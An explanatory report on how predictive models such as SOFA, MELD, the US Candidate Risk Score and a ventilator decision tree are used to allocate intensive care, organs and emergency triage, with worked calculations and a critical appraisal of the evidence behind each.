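# Machine learning in life-and-death medical allocation: triage, organ transplants and end-of-life care

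## How scarce care is allocated and what a predictive model adds

Hospitals and transplant services often have fewer beds, machines or organs than patients who need them. Someone then has to decide who is treated first and, in the worst case, who goes without. This sorting of patients by priority is called triage, and predictive models now play a part in it. A predictive model is a rule that turns a patient's measurements into a number, usually the chance of dying within a set period or a score that stands in for that chance. Statisticians fit the rule to the records of earlier patients. Fitting rules this way is called machine learning, whether the rule is a short formula or a large neural network.

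### Who decides now

Everyone in a crowded emergency department should see a doctor eventually, so nurses and doctors decide the order. They first treat patients who need immediate attention and would get worse without it, while stable patients wait. Jonsen and Edwards, in *Resource Allocation*, call this the common-sense rule. They contrast it with disaster triage, where rescuers may leave the most gravely injured until last, even if those patients might die, because treating them would take time needed for the wider rescue.

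Decisions are harder when some patients will never get the treatment. In 1962 the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center appointed a committee to choose who would receive dialysis, which was then rare and expensive. The committee first considered how likely each candidate was to benefit medically. Too many candidates remained, so it then weighed what each might contribute to society, and ended up preferring popular people to unpopular ones and school graduates to the uneducated. Many bioethicists argued that a lottery would have been fairer.

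About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any time, and surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). The organisation that recovers an organ enters its details into a national computer system, which lists possible recipients in order of priority. The first patient's transplant team must quickly accept or decline the organ, and if it declines, the offer moves to the next patient. Hann and Neuberger's *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* (2023) cites an analysis of US offers from 2007 to 2013 in which centres accepted between 16% and 58% of offers for their first-ranked patients. The analysis also found that refusals substantially raised a patient's odds of dying on the list.

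Ventilators and intensive-care beds run short more rarely. States and hospitals prepare rules for such shortages, called crisis standards of care, which aim to save as many lives as possible with a fixed supply. Under the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), a triage officer makes the choice instead of the doctor treating the patient. The officer, normally a critical-care or emergency physician, ranks everyone who needs intensive care and tells the treating doctor the result. The officer continues this work after admission. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes front-end triage, in which staff decide who gets a ventilator, from back-end triage, in which they reassess patients already on one and may take it away to give to someone else.

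Decisions to limit or stop treatment near death usually involve no queue. The patient decides, or the family when the patient cannot, and doctors supply the prognosis. US rules on organ donation long protected the family's role. *Are you an organ donor?* (Stein, 2026) reported that, until October 2026, the rules forbade transplant teams to raise donation with a family that had not yet decided whether to continue life-sustaining care. Doctors' beliefs about the patient's future still strongly influence these decisions, and Jonsen and Edwards warn that doctors often rate a patient's quality of life much lower than the patient does.

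### SOFA and the crisis plans

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, gives a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, nervous system and kidneys. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher total means worse organ failure. European intensive-care specialists drafted it at a consensus meeting in 1994 and published it in 1996, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. They wanted to quantify organ dysfunction, and the score was only later used to ration care.

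*Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* found SOFA in 15 of 26 state guidelines and a modified version in three more. Walsh and colleagues' description of SOFA as almost ubiquitous in crisis plans is therefore a little too strong for the United States. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* describes New York's plan, which follows the usual steps. Staff first exclude patients with conditions that cause almost immediate death even with aggressive treatment. They then calculate a SOFA score on admission and reassess patients at 48 and 120 hours.

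State planners have set different cutoffs for the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. Under the bands given in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, a patient with a score of 8 falls into the middle of New York's three tiers, but gets the best of four ratings in Maryland and the second-best of four in Colorado.

Most plans also add other factors to the score. In the Pittsburgh policy, patients with the lowest totals are treated first. A patient receives one to four points for the risk of dying in hospital, in steps of about 25 percentage points, and four more if clinicians expect death within a year from an end-stage condition. Frontline essential workers have one point subtracted, as do residents of highly disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Younger patients have priority in a tie, and a random draw settles any ties that remain. At least twice a day, hospital leaders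 and triage officers work out how many patients in the ranking the supply can cover.

### MELD and the liver list

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, ranks candidates for a donor liver in many countries. The original version needs three blood results: bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver clears; creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail; and the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. With "ln" for the natural logarithm, the formula is:

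MELD = 6.43 + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 11.20 × ln(INR)

Any lab result below 1 counts as 1, and the total is capped at 40, so scores range from 6 to 40. A patient with bilirubin of 3.0 mg/dl, creatinine of 1.5 mg/dl and an INR of 1.8 scores 21. If kidney function worsens and creatinine doubles to 3.0, the score rises to 28 and the patient moves up the list.

*Chapter 2 Liver allocation in Eurotransplant*, part of a thesis on the organ exchange that serves eight European countries, traces the formula to a study from 2000. Researchers tried to predict patients' survival over the 90 days after a shunt procedure for complications of cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. Others then found that the score also predicted 90-day deaths in wider groups of patients with cirrhosis. The United States began ranking liver candidates by it in February 2002, and Eurotransplant followed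 in December 2006.

Both had previously relied on a score that included a doctor's grading of confusion and abdominal fluid. Members of Eurotransplant's liver committee complained that centres were using those subjective items to push their patients into a more urgent class. Blood results are harder to manipulate in this way, which was a large part of MELD's appeal.

The formula has changed since. *Improving Liver Allocation*, from the US transplant network OPTN, describes MELD 3.0, which the network scheduled for July 2023. This version has new coefficients, adds albumin (a blood protein) and gives 1.33 extra points to women, whose risk the old score understated. Eurotransplant's *reMELD-Na calculator* gives the version used there since 25 March 2025, which includes blood sodium and which statisticians refitted to Eurotransplant's own patients.

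### Urgency, utility and benefit

SOFA and MELD scores both track how close a patient is to death. Because crisis triage and liver allocation follow different principles, a high SOFA score lowers a patient's priority for care in a crisis, while a high MELD score raises a patient's priority for a liver transplant.

Urgency is how soon a patient is likely to die without the treatment. Utility is how long the patient is expected to live with it. Benefit is expected survival with the treatment minus expected survival without it. *Chapter 1 Introduction* of the Eurotransplant thesis illustrates these criteria with three hypothetical candidates for one organ. The survival times below are invented, but each criterion selects the same candidate as in the thesis.

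| Candidate | Survival without transplant | Survival with transplant | Years gained | Rank by urgency | Rank by utility | Rank by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 months | 2 years | 1.75 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 year | 11 years | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 years | 14 years | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Ranking by urgency gives the organ to patient A, who will die soon even with it. Ranking by utility gives it to patient C, who could have lived for years without it. Ranking by benefit gives it to patient B, but it requires predicting how long each patient would live with the transplant and without it, only one of which will happen.

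Transplant services use different principles to allocate organs, and data cannot show which one is right. Eurotransplant allocates livers by urgency and lungs by benefit. For kidneys it gives more weight to utility, because dialysis can keep patients alive for long periods. The United Kingdom uses its Transplant Benefit Score to rank adults for livers by benefit.

People also disagree about who should receive an organ first. *Benefit in liver transplantation* (Englschalk, Eser and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 502 people in Germany, where the law requires allocation to consider both urgency and the prospect of success. Medical staff, students and other university members tended to favour the candidate who would live longest with the organ. Liver patients were more likely than these groups to favour urgency (24 of 98) or an even balance (34 of 98). The paper calls the majority's preference "benefit",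 although the survey question described what this report calls utility.

Most patients who need a ventilator will die without one, and Walsh and colleagues assume this in their main simulations. If survival without treatment is close to zero for everybody, ranking patients by utility or by benefit produces the same order. Pittsburgh's planners chose not to count long-term survival, because doing so would work against disabled people and people whose lives poverty has shortened. Under their policy, a patient with three years to live has the same priority as one with thirty, other things being equal.

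### From past records to a prediction

Building a model starts with records of past patients. Each record contains inputs, such as blood results and age, and an outcome label, which is the recorded result the model should predict. For MELD, the label is whether the patient died within 90 days. A computer then searches for the coefficients that bring the formula's output closest to the labels. Careful researchers test the model on patients whose records weren't used to fit it, because a model can match past cases by fitting chance patterns that don't hold for other patients. Staff can then enter a new patient's measurements to get a prediction.

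The label, the outcome a model is trained to predict, deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Many people with liver cancer have livers that still work fairly well, so they have a low risk of dying within 90 days and a low MELD score, but they need a transplant before the tumour spreads. This is a target mismatch, a gap between the outcome a model predicts and the outcome that matters to the decision. Transplant services correct for it manually with exception points. In the United States, candidates with the most common liver cancer receive a score three points below the median MELD at transplant, which officials recalculate for the area around each donor hospital and last updated in March 2026, according to HRSA's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026).

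Researchers validated SOFA-2, the 2025 revision of the SOFA score, against death in the intensive-care unit. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* points out that this outcome is affected by discharge practices and misses patients who die after leaving the unit.

A prediction affects care only when someone sets a cut-off, a value above or below which staff act differently. Better surgery can make a cut-off out of date even if the formula stays the same. British doctors generally put patients on the liver transplant list once they score at least 49 on UKELD, the UK counterpart of MELD. A score of 49 corresponds to a 9% risk of dying within a year on the list. When researchers developed UKELD, that was higher than the risk of dying in the first year after a transplant. By 2022 the risk after a transplant had fallen to 5%, and Hann and Neuberger suggest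 that there is now a case for a lower cut-off.

### A good ranking with the wrong risks

Researchers judge a model on two properties that are easy to confuse, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model separates patients who have the outcome from those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* says that in the original report on SOFA-2, the AUC for mortality was 0.79, against 0.77 for the old score. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30% risk will have the outcome.

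Suppose ten patients enter intensive care and two die. The model had put the risk of death at 90% and 70% for the two who died, and at 80%, 60%, 60%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 40% and 40% for the eight survivors. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives 16 pairs, and the patient who died had the higher risk in 15 of them. The AUC is therefore 15/16, or 0.94, far better than SOFA's. But the ten risks add up to 5.9, so the model predicted about six deaths when there were two.

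Dividing every risk by three lowers the expected number of deaths to about two but leaves the AUC at 0.94, because the patients stay in the same order. A model that gives all ten patients a 20% risk has the opposite problem. It predicts exactly two deaths, but its AUC is 0.5.

Whether poor calibration does harm depends on how the risks are used. The inflated risks do no damage if staff only need to rank these ten patients. But a rule like Pittsburgh's puts everyone with a risk above 75% in the worst band for hospital survival. With the inflated risks, that band includes two of the ten patients, one of whom survived. With the corrected risks, it includes none of them, since the highest risk is 30%.

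Benefit scores are more sensitive to miscalibration because they subtract one prediction from another. Suppose one patient would live 1 year without a transplant and 6 with it, and another would live 4 years without and 8 with. The first would gain 5 years and the second 4. If a model halves everyone's predicted survival without a transplant, it still ranks the two patients correctly on that measure, at 0.5 and 2 years. But the predicted gains become 5.5 and 6 years, so the organ goes to the second patient, who would benefit less.

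A score that is well calibrated for patients overall can still be miscalibrated for particular groups. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* that Black patients died less often than White patients with equivalent SOFA scores.

### How far the number settles the matter

A model is used to inform a decision when a doctor considers its prediction alongside everything else and may ignore it. It is used to recommend a decision when a protocol or software links the prediction to an action, such as admission to intensive care, but the clinician can still depart from it. It is used to make the decision when a fixed rule determines the outcome from the prediction and nobody may overrule that outcome on clinical grounds.

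In Eurotransplant's liver system, how much a patient's score decides depends largely on each country's rules. In Germany and the Netherlands, a candidate's rank depends entirely on the higher of the MELD score and any exception score. In Austria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovenia, the centre that procured the liver may choose a patient from its own list. Even in Germany, the score determines only the order of offers, since surgeons can refuse them.

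Even when a person makes the final decision, they may have little discretion. Pittsburgh's triage officer is an experienced physician, but the policy bars the officer from using any principle it does not contain. A family can appeal the first allocation only by claiming that the team miscalculated the score or misapplied a tiebreaker. The score therefore nearly determines the first allocation, although it includes a clinician's judgment about the patient's survival over the coming year.

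Several of the most consequential systems are regression formulas, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. MELD fits on one line, and the Transplant Benefit Score uses 28 variables. Deep neural networks pass their inputs through many layers of calculation, with far more coefficients than anyone could inspect. They can use scans and written notes, which a formula like MELD cannot.

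The difference matters for appeals. Pittsburgh's team can recalculate a score and explain it to a family, which would be much harder with a network. It matters less for most other disputes, because both kinds of model learn from records of patients whom doctors had chosen to treat or not to treat, predict whatever label those records contain, and need a person to pick the principle and the cut-off. For example, checking every step of a MELD calculation would not tell a family whether death within 90 days was the right outcome to predict.

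There are three main positions on how much of the decision to delegate to a model. Supporters of ranking think predicted outcomes should determine who receives scarce care first, because a tested and public score is more consistent than individual judgment and may save more lives. Supporters of advisory models want clinicians to see the predictions but make the decision themselves and remain responsible for it. Opponents of delegation think no model should decide who receives care, either because the records cannot support the predictions or because patients are owed a decision from someone who is accountable for it.

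## The case for ranking patients by predicted outcome

If a hospital has ten ventilators and fourteen patients who need one, four patients will go without, however the staff choose them. Supporters of ranking start from this shortage and argue that a hospital without a score still rations care and relies on predictions, but the doctors on duty make those predictions in their heads, where nobody can check them.

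### A written rule against bedside judgment

In *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?*, an essay from Harvard Medical School's bioethics journal, Segal gives the example of two patients in an emergency department. One has difficulty speaking and may be having a stroke. The other is barely conscious after a car crash and may be bleeding inside the skull. Both need a brain scan immediately. Staff are supposed to take the most urgent case first, but they can't tell from that rule which of the two it is, so the order depends on the judgment of whoever is there.

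Segal thinks this judgment often goes wrong. Doctors disagree about prognosis, and those competing for the same resource can exaggerate how ill their patients are. A doctor also owes the patient in the room the best possible care, which makes it hard to hold something back for a stranger who would benefit more. Because it is painful to tell patients that someone else came first, most never learn that rationing affected their care. Software has no relationship with any patient and would apply the same rule to all of them. If hospitals published the rule, patients could appeal decisions made under it, and the public could debate the values behind it.

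Segal takes no side on whether urgency, utility or something else should determine priority, but argues that an algorithm can bring the care people receive closer to whatever principle their society has chosen. People who disagree about ethics can all accept this argument, but it depends heavily on the quality of the predictions. Segal acknowledges this and advises against relying on algorithms to ration care until the technology has "substantially matured".

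Consistency is worth less if the predictions are wrong. Suppose the principle is to treat the patients most likely to survive. A model that underestimates the chances of people with kidney disease will rank them too low every time, whereas doctors would probably err in different directions. Supporters can reply that researchers can find and correct a consistent error in a published formula, while doctors' scattered errors usually go unnoticed.

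The existing alternative, hospitals' written rules, is untested. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, point out that clinicians, officials and ethicists wrote the US states' ventilator guidelines from expert opinion, and that no hospital had ever used them. Nobody could ethically run a trial of the guidelines, so records of past patients are the only evidence on whether they would save lives.

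### Discretion in the US heart queue

Since October 2018 the United States has sorted adult heart transplant candidates into six statuses, with Status 1 the most urgent. A candidate's status depends mainly on measurements of blood flow and on treatment, such as drugs that strengthen the heartbeat or a mechanical pump. Because the hospital chooses the treatment, it has some control over the patient's place in the queue. William Parker, a physician at the University of Chicago, made this point in Medical Xpress (2019) and added that hospitals have much less discretion over livers because MELD uses laboratory values.

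Parker's team had studied 29,199 candidates at 113 centres between 2006 and 2015, when there were only three tiers, and estimated the five-year survival benefit of transplantation at each centre, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Do hospitals have too much control over who receives heart transplants?* When the team re-coded candidates under the six-tier rules, the benefit became more even across centres. But the re-coding could not account for hospitals changing their practices in response to the new rules, which Parker thought likely.

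Doctors have since often asked regional review boards for exceptions to the standard criteria, which they can do if they believe a patient is as sick as those in a higher status. *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution* (Fatma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38.6% of 26,300 candidates used exception requests between October 2018 and September 2024, and that the share rose over time. The boards refused fewer than 5% of requests.

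Parker and others have proposed replacing or supplementing the statuses with the US Candidate Risk Score (US-CRS), which predicts death within six weeks without a transplant. Zhang, Narang and Jasseron (2024), in *Development and validation of a risk score predicting death without transplant*, developed it from the records of 16,905 candidates, 796 of whom died without a transplant. It uses five laboratory results: albumin, bilirubin, sodium, a measure of kidney filtration, and a hormone that a strained heart releases. It also includes whether the patient has had certain kinds of short-term mechanical support and whether they have a long-term implanted pump.

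The score had an AUC of 0.79 on records the researchers had set aside for testing, compared with 0.68 for the six statuses, according to Medical Dialogues. *Evaluation of the OPTN Six-Status Heart Allocation System* found that adding six patient characteristics to the statuses significantly improved predictions of death over six months.

Parker's group had expected deep learning to be much more accurate, but Parker told Medical Xpress (2024) that "a pretty standard regression" predicted deaths well, which he credited to the choice of variables. So in this case, supporters of ranking do not need a complex model that nobody can explain.

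Fatma and colleagues used the US-CRS to check whether exceptions were going to the sickest patients. In the top two statuses, 1,293 candidates had exceptions and 850 met the standard criteria. A score below 40 out of 50 put a candidate outside the riskiest fifth. In Status 1, 33% of candidates with exceptions scored below 40, compared with 2% of the others. In Status 2, the figures were 41% and 19%.

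Supporters can reasonably take this as evidence that discretion diverts hearts from the sickest patients, but the comparison is partly circular. The US-CRS counts ECMO, a machine that takes over for the heart and lungs, as a sign of high risk. Among Status 1 candidates, 72% of those who met the standard criteria were on ECMO, compared with only 5% of those with exceptions. An exception would look unjustified if the patient was in danger for a reason the score leaves out, and the researchers did not review the doctors' written reasons.

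The score also discriminated less well among the most urgent candidates. In Statuses 1 and 2, its AUC was 0.72 for candidates who met the standard criteria and 0.68 for those with exceptions. In Statuses 3 and 4, it was above 0.8 for both groups. Most exceptions in the top statuses did go to patients who scored 40 or more, and in Statuses 3 and 4 candidates with exceptions generally scored higher than those without.

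The national transplant network's heart committee heard the proposal in March 2024. Members asked how implanted pumps affected blood results and whether the score would work in practice. They also worried about bias from patients who leave the list when they receive a heart, since those patients tend to be sicker. Lyden, White and Parker responded with a second version in *Exploring a New Framework for US Heart Allocation*.

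US-CRS 2.0 predicts whether a patient will die on the waiting list or be removed from it for worsening health. Among 18,877 candidates, there were 923 such removals and 765 deaths. The model estimates the risk for the coming week from the latest measurements and then combines the weekly risks. If the risk stayed at 2% a week, the risk over six weeks would be 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. To correct for patients who left the list because they received a heart, the model gives extra weight to similar patients who were still waiting.

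The researchers tested this version on groups of candidates who were waiting at the same time in 2023, because those are the people an allocation rule must rank. Its predicted risks were somewhat too low for Status 2 candidates and too high for Status 6 candidates. In August 2025 the committee heard that the new score had consistently outperformed the statuses, and that using it for allocation would give urgent patients better priority with little effect on how far organs travel. Members agreed to keep evaluating it but made no decision, according to OPTN (2025).

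### OPOM and the liver list

A score already ranks candidates for liver transplants, so supporters argue that a better one would save more lives. Bertsimas, Kung and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Development and validation of an optimized prediction of mortality*, which introduced a model called OPOM. It predicts whether a candidate will die or become unfit for a transplant within three months. A label that records only deaths within 90 days can miss candidates who lose their chance of a new liver because they become too ill for surgery.

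OPOM uses decision trees, which sort patients into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether bilirubin is above a certain level. A patient's predicted risk is the share of past patients in the same final group who died or became unfit for a transplant. MELD gives each blood result the same weight for everyone, whereas a tree can use one creatinine cut-off for patients with high bilirubin and a different one for the rest.

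The researchers trained the trees on the national records of US transplant candidates. They then used the Liver Simulated Allocation Model, software that replays the arrival of candidates and donor livers under a chosen allocation rule. Replacing MELD with OPOM in the simulation reduced deaths by about 418 a year (range 407 to 428).

### Choosing the trade-offs openly

OPOM still ranks patients by urgency but is designed to measure it better. Other designs combine urgency with other principles. *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* ranks liver candidates by predicted survival after a transplant, but adds a threshold to protect urgent patients. The threshold is a 30% predicted risk of dying within 90 days on the waiting list, and the paper also tests 20% and 40%.

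Its designers chose 30% because about a quarter of the candidates they studied faced a risk that high. That does not justify giving a patient with a 29% risk less protection than one with 31%. Still, critics can see the threshold and propose another one, which they cannot do with a doctor's private sense of what is too risky.

*Ethics-by-design* (Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to make such choices when there are many aims. Its case study is organ allocation, where each candidate's score is a weighted sum of points for urgency, expected survival after a transplant, distance from the donor and other factors. Committees had usually proposed a few sets of weights, waited for simulations of each, and argued about the results.

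The researchers instead simulated many sets of weights and trained a model to predict the outcomes of sets they had not simulated. An optimisation program can then search for the weights that best serve one aim while keeping the others within limits. A committee might ask for the fewest deaths on the waiting list, provided that the average distance organs travel stays within a set limit and patients with rare blood types are not disadvantaged. It could then relax the distance limit to see how many deaths that would avoid.

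Committee members must still decide how many extra miles of travel a life is worth, but the program shows them the trade-offs of each choice before they vote. It can also show that one proposed set of weights is worse than another on every aim. The US network's lung committee used this kind of analysis to design the points system that has ranked lung candidates since March 2023.

Military medics may have no agreed principle for software to follow. In 2022 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced In the Moment, a programme to study algorithms for decisions on which trusted experts disagree, such as battlefield triage. It aims to measure the traits that guide people's decisions and build software that matches those of a chosen decision-maker.

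*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), a study for the programme, found that instructions could shift a language model's choices towards a given trait, such as fairness or willingness to take risks. It used 62 medical triage scenarios, written for the study and covering six traits. The models were small and are now long out of date, and the study measured whether their choices matched the trait, not whether more casualties would live.

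### A decision tree for ventilators

Staff can take a ventilator back from a patient, unlike a transplanted organ. Grand-Clément and colleagues therefore designed a rule that covers a patient's whole time on a ventilator. Like New York's guideline, it has three decision points, at the start of treatment, at 48 hours and at 120 hours.

At each check, the patient's state consists of their SOFA score and whether it has gone up or down since the last check. Some versions also include which of ten groups the patient belongs to, based on age or on age and other illnesses. Staff can either provide the ventilator, or withhold or remove it. Past records supply the probability of moving from each state to each possible state at the next check, or to death or survival. This kind of model is called a Markov decision process.

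The model gives each final outcome a penalty, and the best rule has the lowest expected penalty. Survival has a penalty of 1 and death has a penalty of 100. Both rise by 10% for each further period on the ventilator, to discourage long use. For patients who go without the ventilator, the penalty for survival rises by half and the penalty for death falls by a third. The model follows only one patient, so the lower penalty for these deaths accounts for the other patients who could use the machine.

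The calculation starts at the last decision and works backwards. If V is the lowest expected cost from a given point onwards, then:

V(state now) = the lowest value, over the two actions, of [cost now + Σ probability of next state × V(next state)]

A patient at the 120-hour check might have a 30% chance of surviving with the ventilator and a 5% chance without it. At that check, the model assigns a penalty of 121 to death on the ventilator and 1.21 to survival on it, so keeping the patient on it has an expected penalty of 0.70 × 121 + 0.30 × 1.21, or about 85. Without the ventilator, the penalties are 80.7 for death and 1.8 for survival, so removing it has an expected penalty of 0.95 × 80.7 + 0.05 × 1.8, or about 77. The model selects removal because its expected penalty is lower. If the patient had a 40% chance of surviving with the ventilator, keeping it would have an expected penalty of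 about 73, and the patient would stay on it.

The decision changes when the chance of surviving with the ventilator is about 37%, which depends on the costs the researchers chose. If they had adjusted the costs for patients without a ventilator by a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.5, the decision would change at about 21%. They report that the policies performed similarly in the simulation over a wide range of costs. But two rules can lead to the same number of deaths and still take ventilators from different patients, so the choice of costs needs as much public debate as the choice of inputs.

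Once the model has the lowest penalty for every state at 120 hours, it uses those values to calculate the best action at 48 hours, and then at the start. This could produce a separate instruction for every state, which staff would struggle to follow in a crisis or explain to a family, so the researchers required each decision point to use a small decision tree.

The algorithm fits a tree for the last decision point, recalculates the expected costs under that tree, and uses them to fit the tree for the previous decision point. Simplifying the finished rule would not be enough, because its early decisions are based on staff following the full version later. This method does not guarantee the best possible set of trees.

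When ventilators run out, the version that uses only SOFA excludes patients who score 11 or more at the start, or 10 or more at a later check. New York's guideline is stricter at later checks, where it can exclude some patients who score above 7 and are not improving.

The data came from 807 patients with COVID-19 who were on ventilators in Montefiore's hospitals in the Bronx in spring 2020, 543 of whom died. The hospitals used as many as 253 ventilators at once for these patients and never ran out, so the researchers simulated shortages. They drew patients at random from the records, limited the number of ventilators, and assumed that 99% of excluded patients would die. The results below assume 180 ventilators, and excess deaths are those above the 543 that occurred without a shortage.

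| Rule when ventilators run out | Average deaths | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York guideline | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Decision tree using SOFA | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Best rule without the tree requirement | 568.5 | 25.5 |

In a group of 807 patients, the decision tree led to about 9 fewer excess deaths (22%) than New York's guideline and about 11 fewer (26%) than first come, first served. Requiring a simple rule led to between five and six more deaths.

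New York's guideline saved only two or three more lives than first come, first served, even though it requires staff to take ventilators away from patients. It performed particularly poorly at the start of treatment. More than 40% of the patients it would have excluded at that point actually survived on a ventilator, compared with 32.7% of all the patients, so choosing at random would have excluded fewer survivors.

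These patients were on ventilators because their lungs had failed, and only one of SOFA's six parts covers the lungs. Many had low scores when they went on a ventilator. The average was 3.7 then and about 6 at both later checks, so the guideline's timetable may not suit the course of COVID-19 either. But the decision tree used the same score and did better with different cut-offs, which suggests that much of the problem was how the guideline used SOFA.

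Adding age and other illnesses to the tree did not save significantly more lives, and adding age alone led to more deaths than using SOFA alone. Grand-Clément and colleagues suggest two explanations. The more convincing one is that each extra input divides the 807 patients into smaller groups, which makes the estimated probabilities less reliable. They also suggest that age may be a poor predictor of death from COVID-19, but this is doubtful because the survivors in their data were significantly younger than the patients who died.

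### What the simulated lives depend on

The 418 lives a year for OPOM and the nine for the ventilator tree come from simulations, so they depend on assumptions about events that never happened. Every patient in the Montefiore records had a ventilator, so the records cannot show who would have survived without one. The researchers gave everyone a rule excluded the same probability of death, 99% in the main results, and assigned those who did not die in the simulation the outcome in their records. Their clinical colleagues thought 90% or 95% was reasonable.

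For any fixed rule, the expected number of excess deaths is this probability multiplied by the number of excluded patients who actually survived. Lowering the probability from 99% to 90% would reduce the decision tree's advantage over New York's guideline from 8.8 lives to 8.0. At zero the advantage would disappear, because nobody would need the ventilator. The 22% reduction would stay the same at any probability above zero, but only if every patient had the same probability.

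New York's guideline excludes some patients with moderate SOFA scores whom the tree would keep on a ventilator, and those patients may have a better chance of surviving without one than patients who score 11 or more. If so, the simulation overstates the deaths that the guideline would cause and makes the tree look better than it is. The finding that more than 40% of the patients excluded at the start had survived is stronger evidence against the guideline than the simulated death toll, because it uses only recorded outcomes.

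The tree also had an advantage because the researchers estimated its probabilities from the same 807 patients they used in the simulation, while New York's planners wrote their guideline in 2015 for disasters such as hurricanes and influenza. Some of the tree's lead may come from fitting one group of hospitals during one wave of a new disease. The paper's narrow confidence interval for the tree, 573.4 to 574.7 deaths, reflects only chance differences between simulation runs, not uncertainty about the assumptions.

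Simulations of organ allocation need more assumptions. If a liver goes to a different patient, the simulation has to predict how long the first patient would survive without it, how long the second would live with it, and whether each surgeon would accept the offer. These predictions all come from records made under the old allocation rule, and the estimate of 418 lives depends on them. The heart score's AUC depends on them much less because researchers compared the score with actual deaths, although patients who received a heart early still leave gaps in the data.

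Hospitals may also change their behaviour when the rule changes. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* that designers should plan for this. The US-CRS gives hospitals less to manipulate than the six statuses do, since most of its inputs are laboratory results, but short-term mechanical support still raises a patient's score. Its designers reduced the problem by not counting balloon pumps and pumps inserted through a blood vessel, which hospitals use widely in Status 2. A simulation that assumes doctors will treat patients as before cannot show how much manipulation would remain. Finding out requires changing the rule in a working transplant service, as the United Kingdom did for livers in 2018.

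## The case for models that advise while clinicians decide

Supporters of advisory models agree with supporters of ranking that clinicians' unaided judgment is inconsistent. But they think clinicians know things about a patient that no record contains, so they want a nurse or doctor who has met the patient to decide whether to follow the model's advice.

A model draws on data from far more patients than any nurse will ever meet, but it has only the inputs that staff have entered. A nurse can see that a patient's skin has turned grey, or that a man who calls his chest pain mild is gripping the chair. If the model only advises, the nurse can act on such signs, and patients and families can hold a person responsible for the decision.

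Emergency triage is the best-developed example, and it suits advice better than organ allocation does. A nurse who has given a patient too low a priority can raise it an hour later, but a surgeon can't take back a transplanted liver. Triage also has plenty of room for improvement. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, by Sibilio, Van Grootven and Mettler, cites studies in which between 14.5% and 33% of patients received the wrong priority, even though hospitals use validated triage scales.

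### A triage tool in three emergency departments

Many triage nurses sort patients into five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. Between May 2021 and April 2023, three emergency departments in one US health system introduced software that recommends a level. Andrew Taylor and colleagues used patient visits to evaluate the software's effects. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) used the same visits to estimate its value to the hospitals.

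The software uses details that nurses already record: age, sex, how the patient arrived, vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems. It estimates the patient's risk of needing critical care (defined as dying in hospital or entering intensive care), needing emergency surgery, and being admitted. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the risk of admission.

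The nurse gets the recommendation within seconds, with an explanation in ordinary language. The explanation comes from Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs according to how much each one raised or lowered it. The nurse can choose any level.

The researchers compared the 180 days before the software arrived at each site with the 180 days after, covering 170,723 visits. Nurses placed 23.9% of patients in levels 4 and 5 before and 35.4% after. The share in level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%, and the share in the two most urgent levels fell from 27.3% to 24.9%. Patients in levels 4 and 5 can often go to a fast-track area where they don't need a bed, and the median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other differences between the periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the software.

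The software therefore mainly moved patients down the scale. Shorter stays are a clear benefit only if those patients were safe to move. To check, a hospital would have to compare how many of the patients who turned out to need critical care were assigned to level 1 or 2 before the change and after it. Figures on patient flow don't show this. The analysis also excluded the 2.2% of patients who left before staff had decided what to do with them, some of whom may have left because they were triaged badly.

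Without random assignment, other changes could explain part of the result. The two consecutive 180-day periods fell in different seasons and spanned several waves of COVID-19. The staggered start reduces this problem a little, because no single event could have coincided with the software's introduction in all three departments.

Levin and colleagues also say that the time saved made room for 9.6% more visits. But if the total hours of care stay the same, 5% shorter stays make room for only about 5% more patients, so some of the increase probably had another cause. This matters because the extra visits account for most of the $12.6 million by which they estimate the hospitals' operating margin rose. They also assume that most costs are fixed. If every visit costs the same to provide, the gain falls to $0.9 million. Some of the authors work for Danaher, a diagnostics company.

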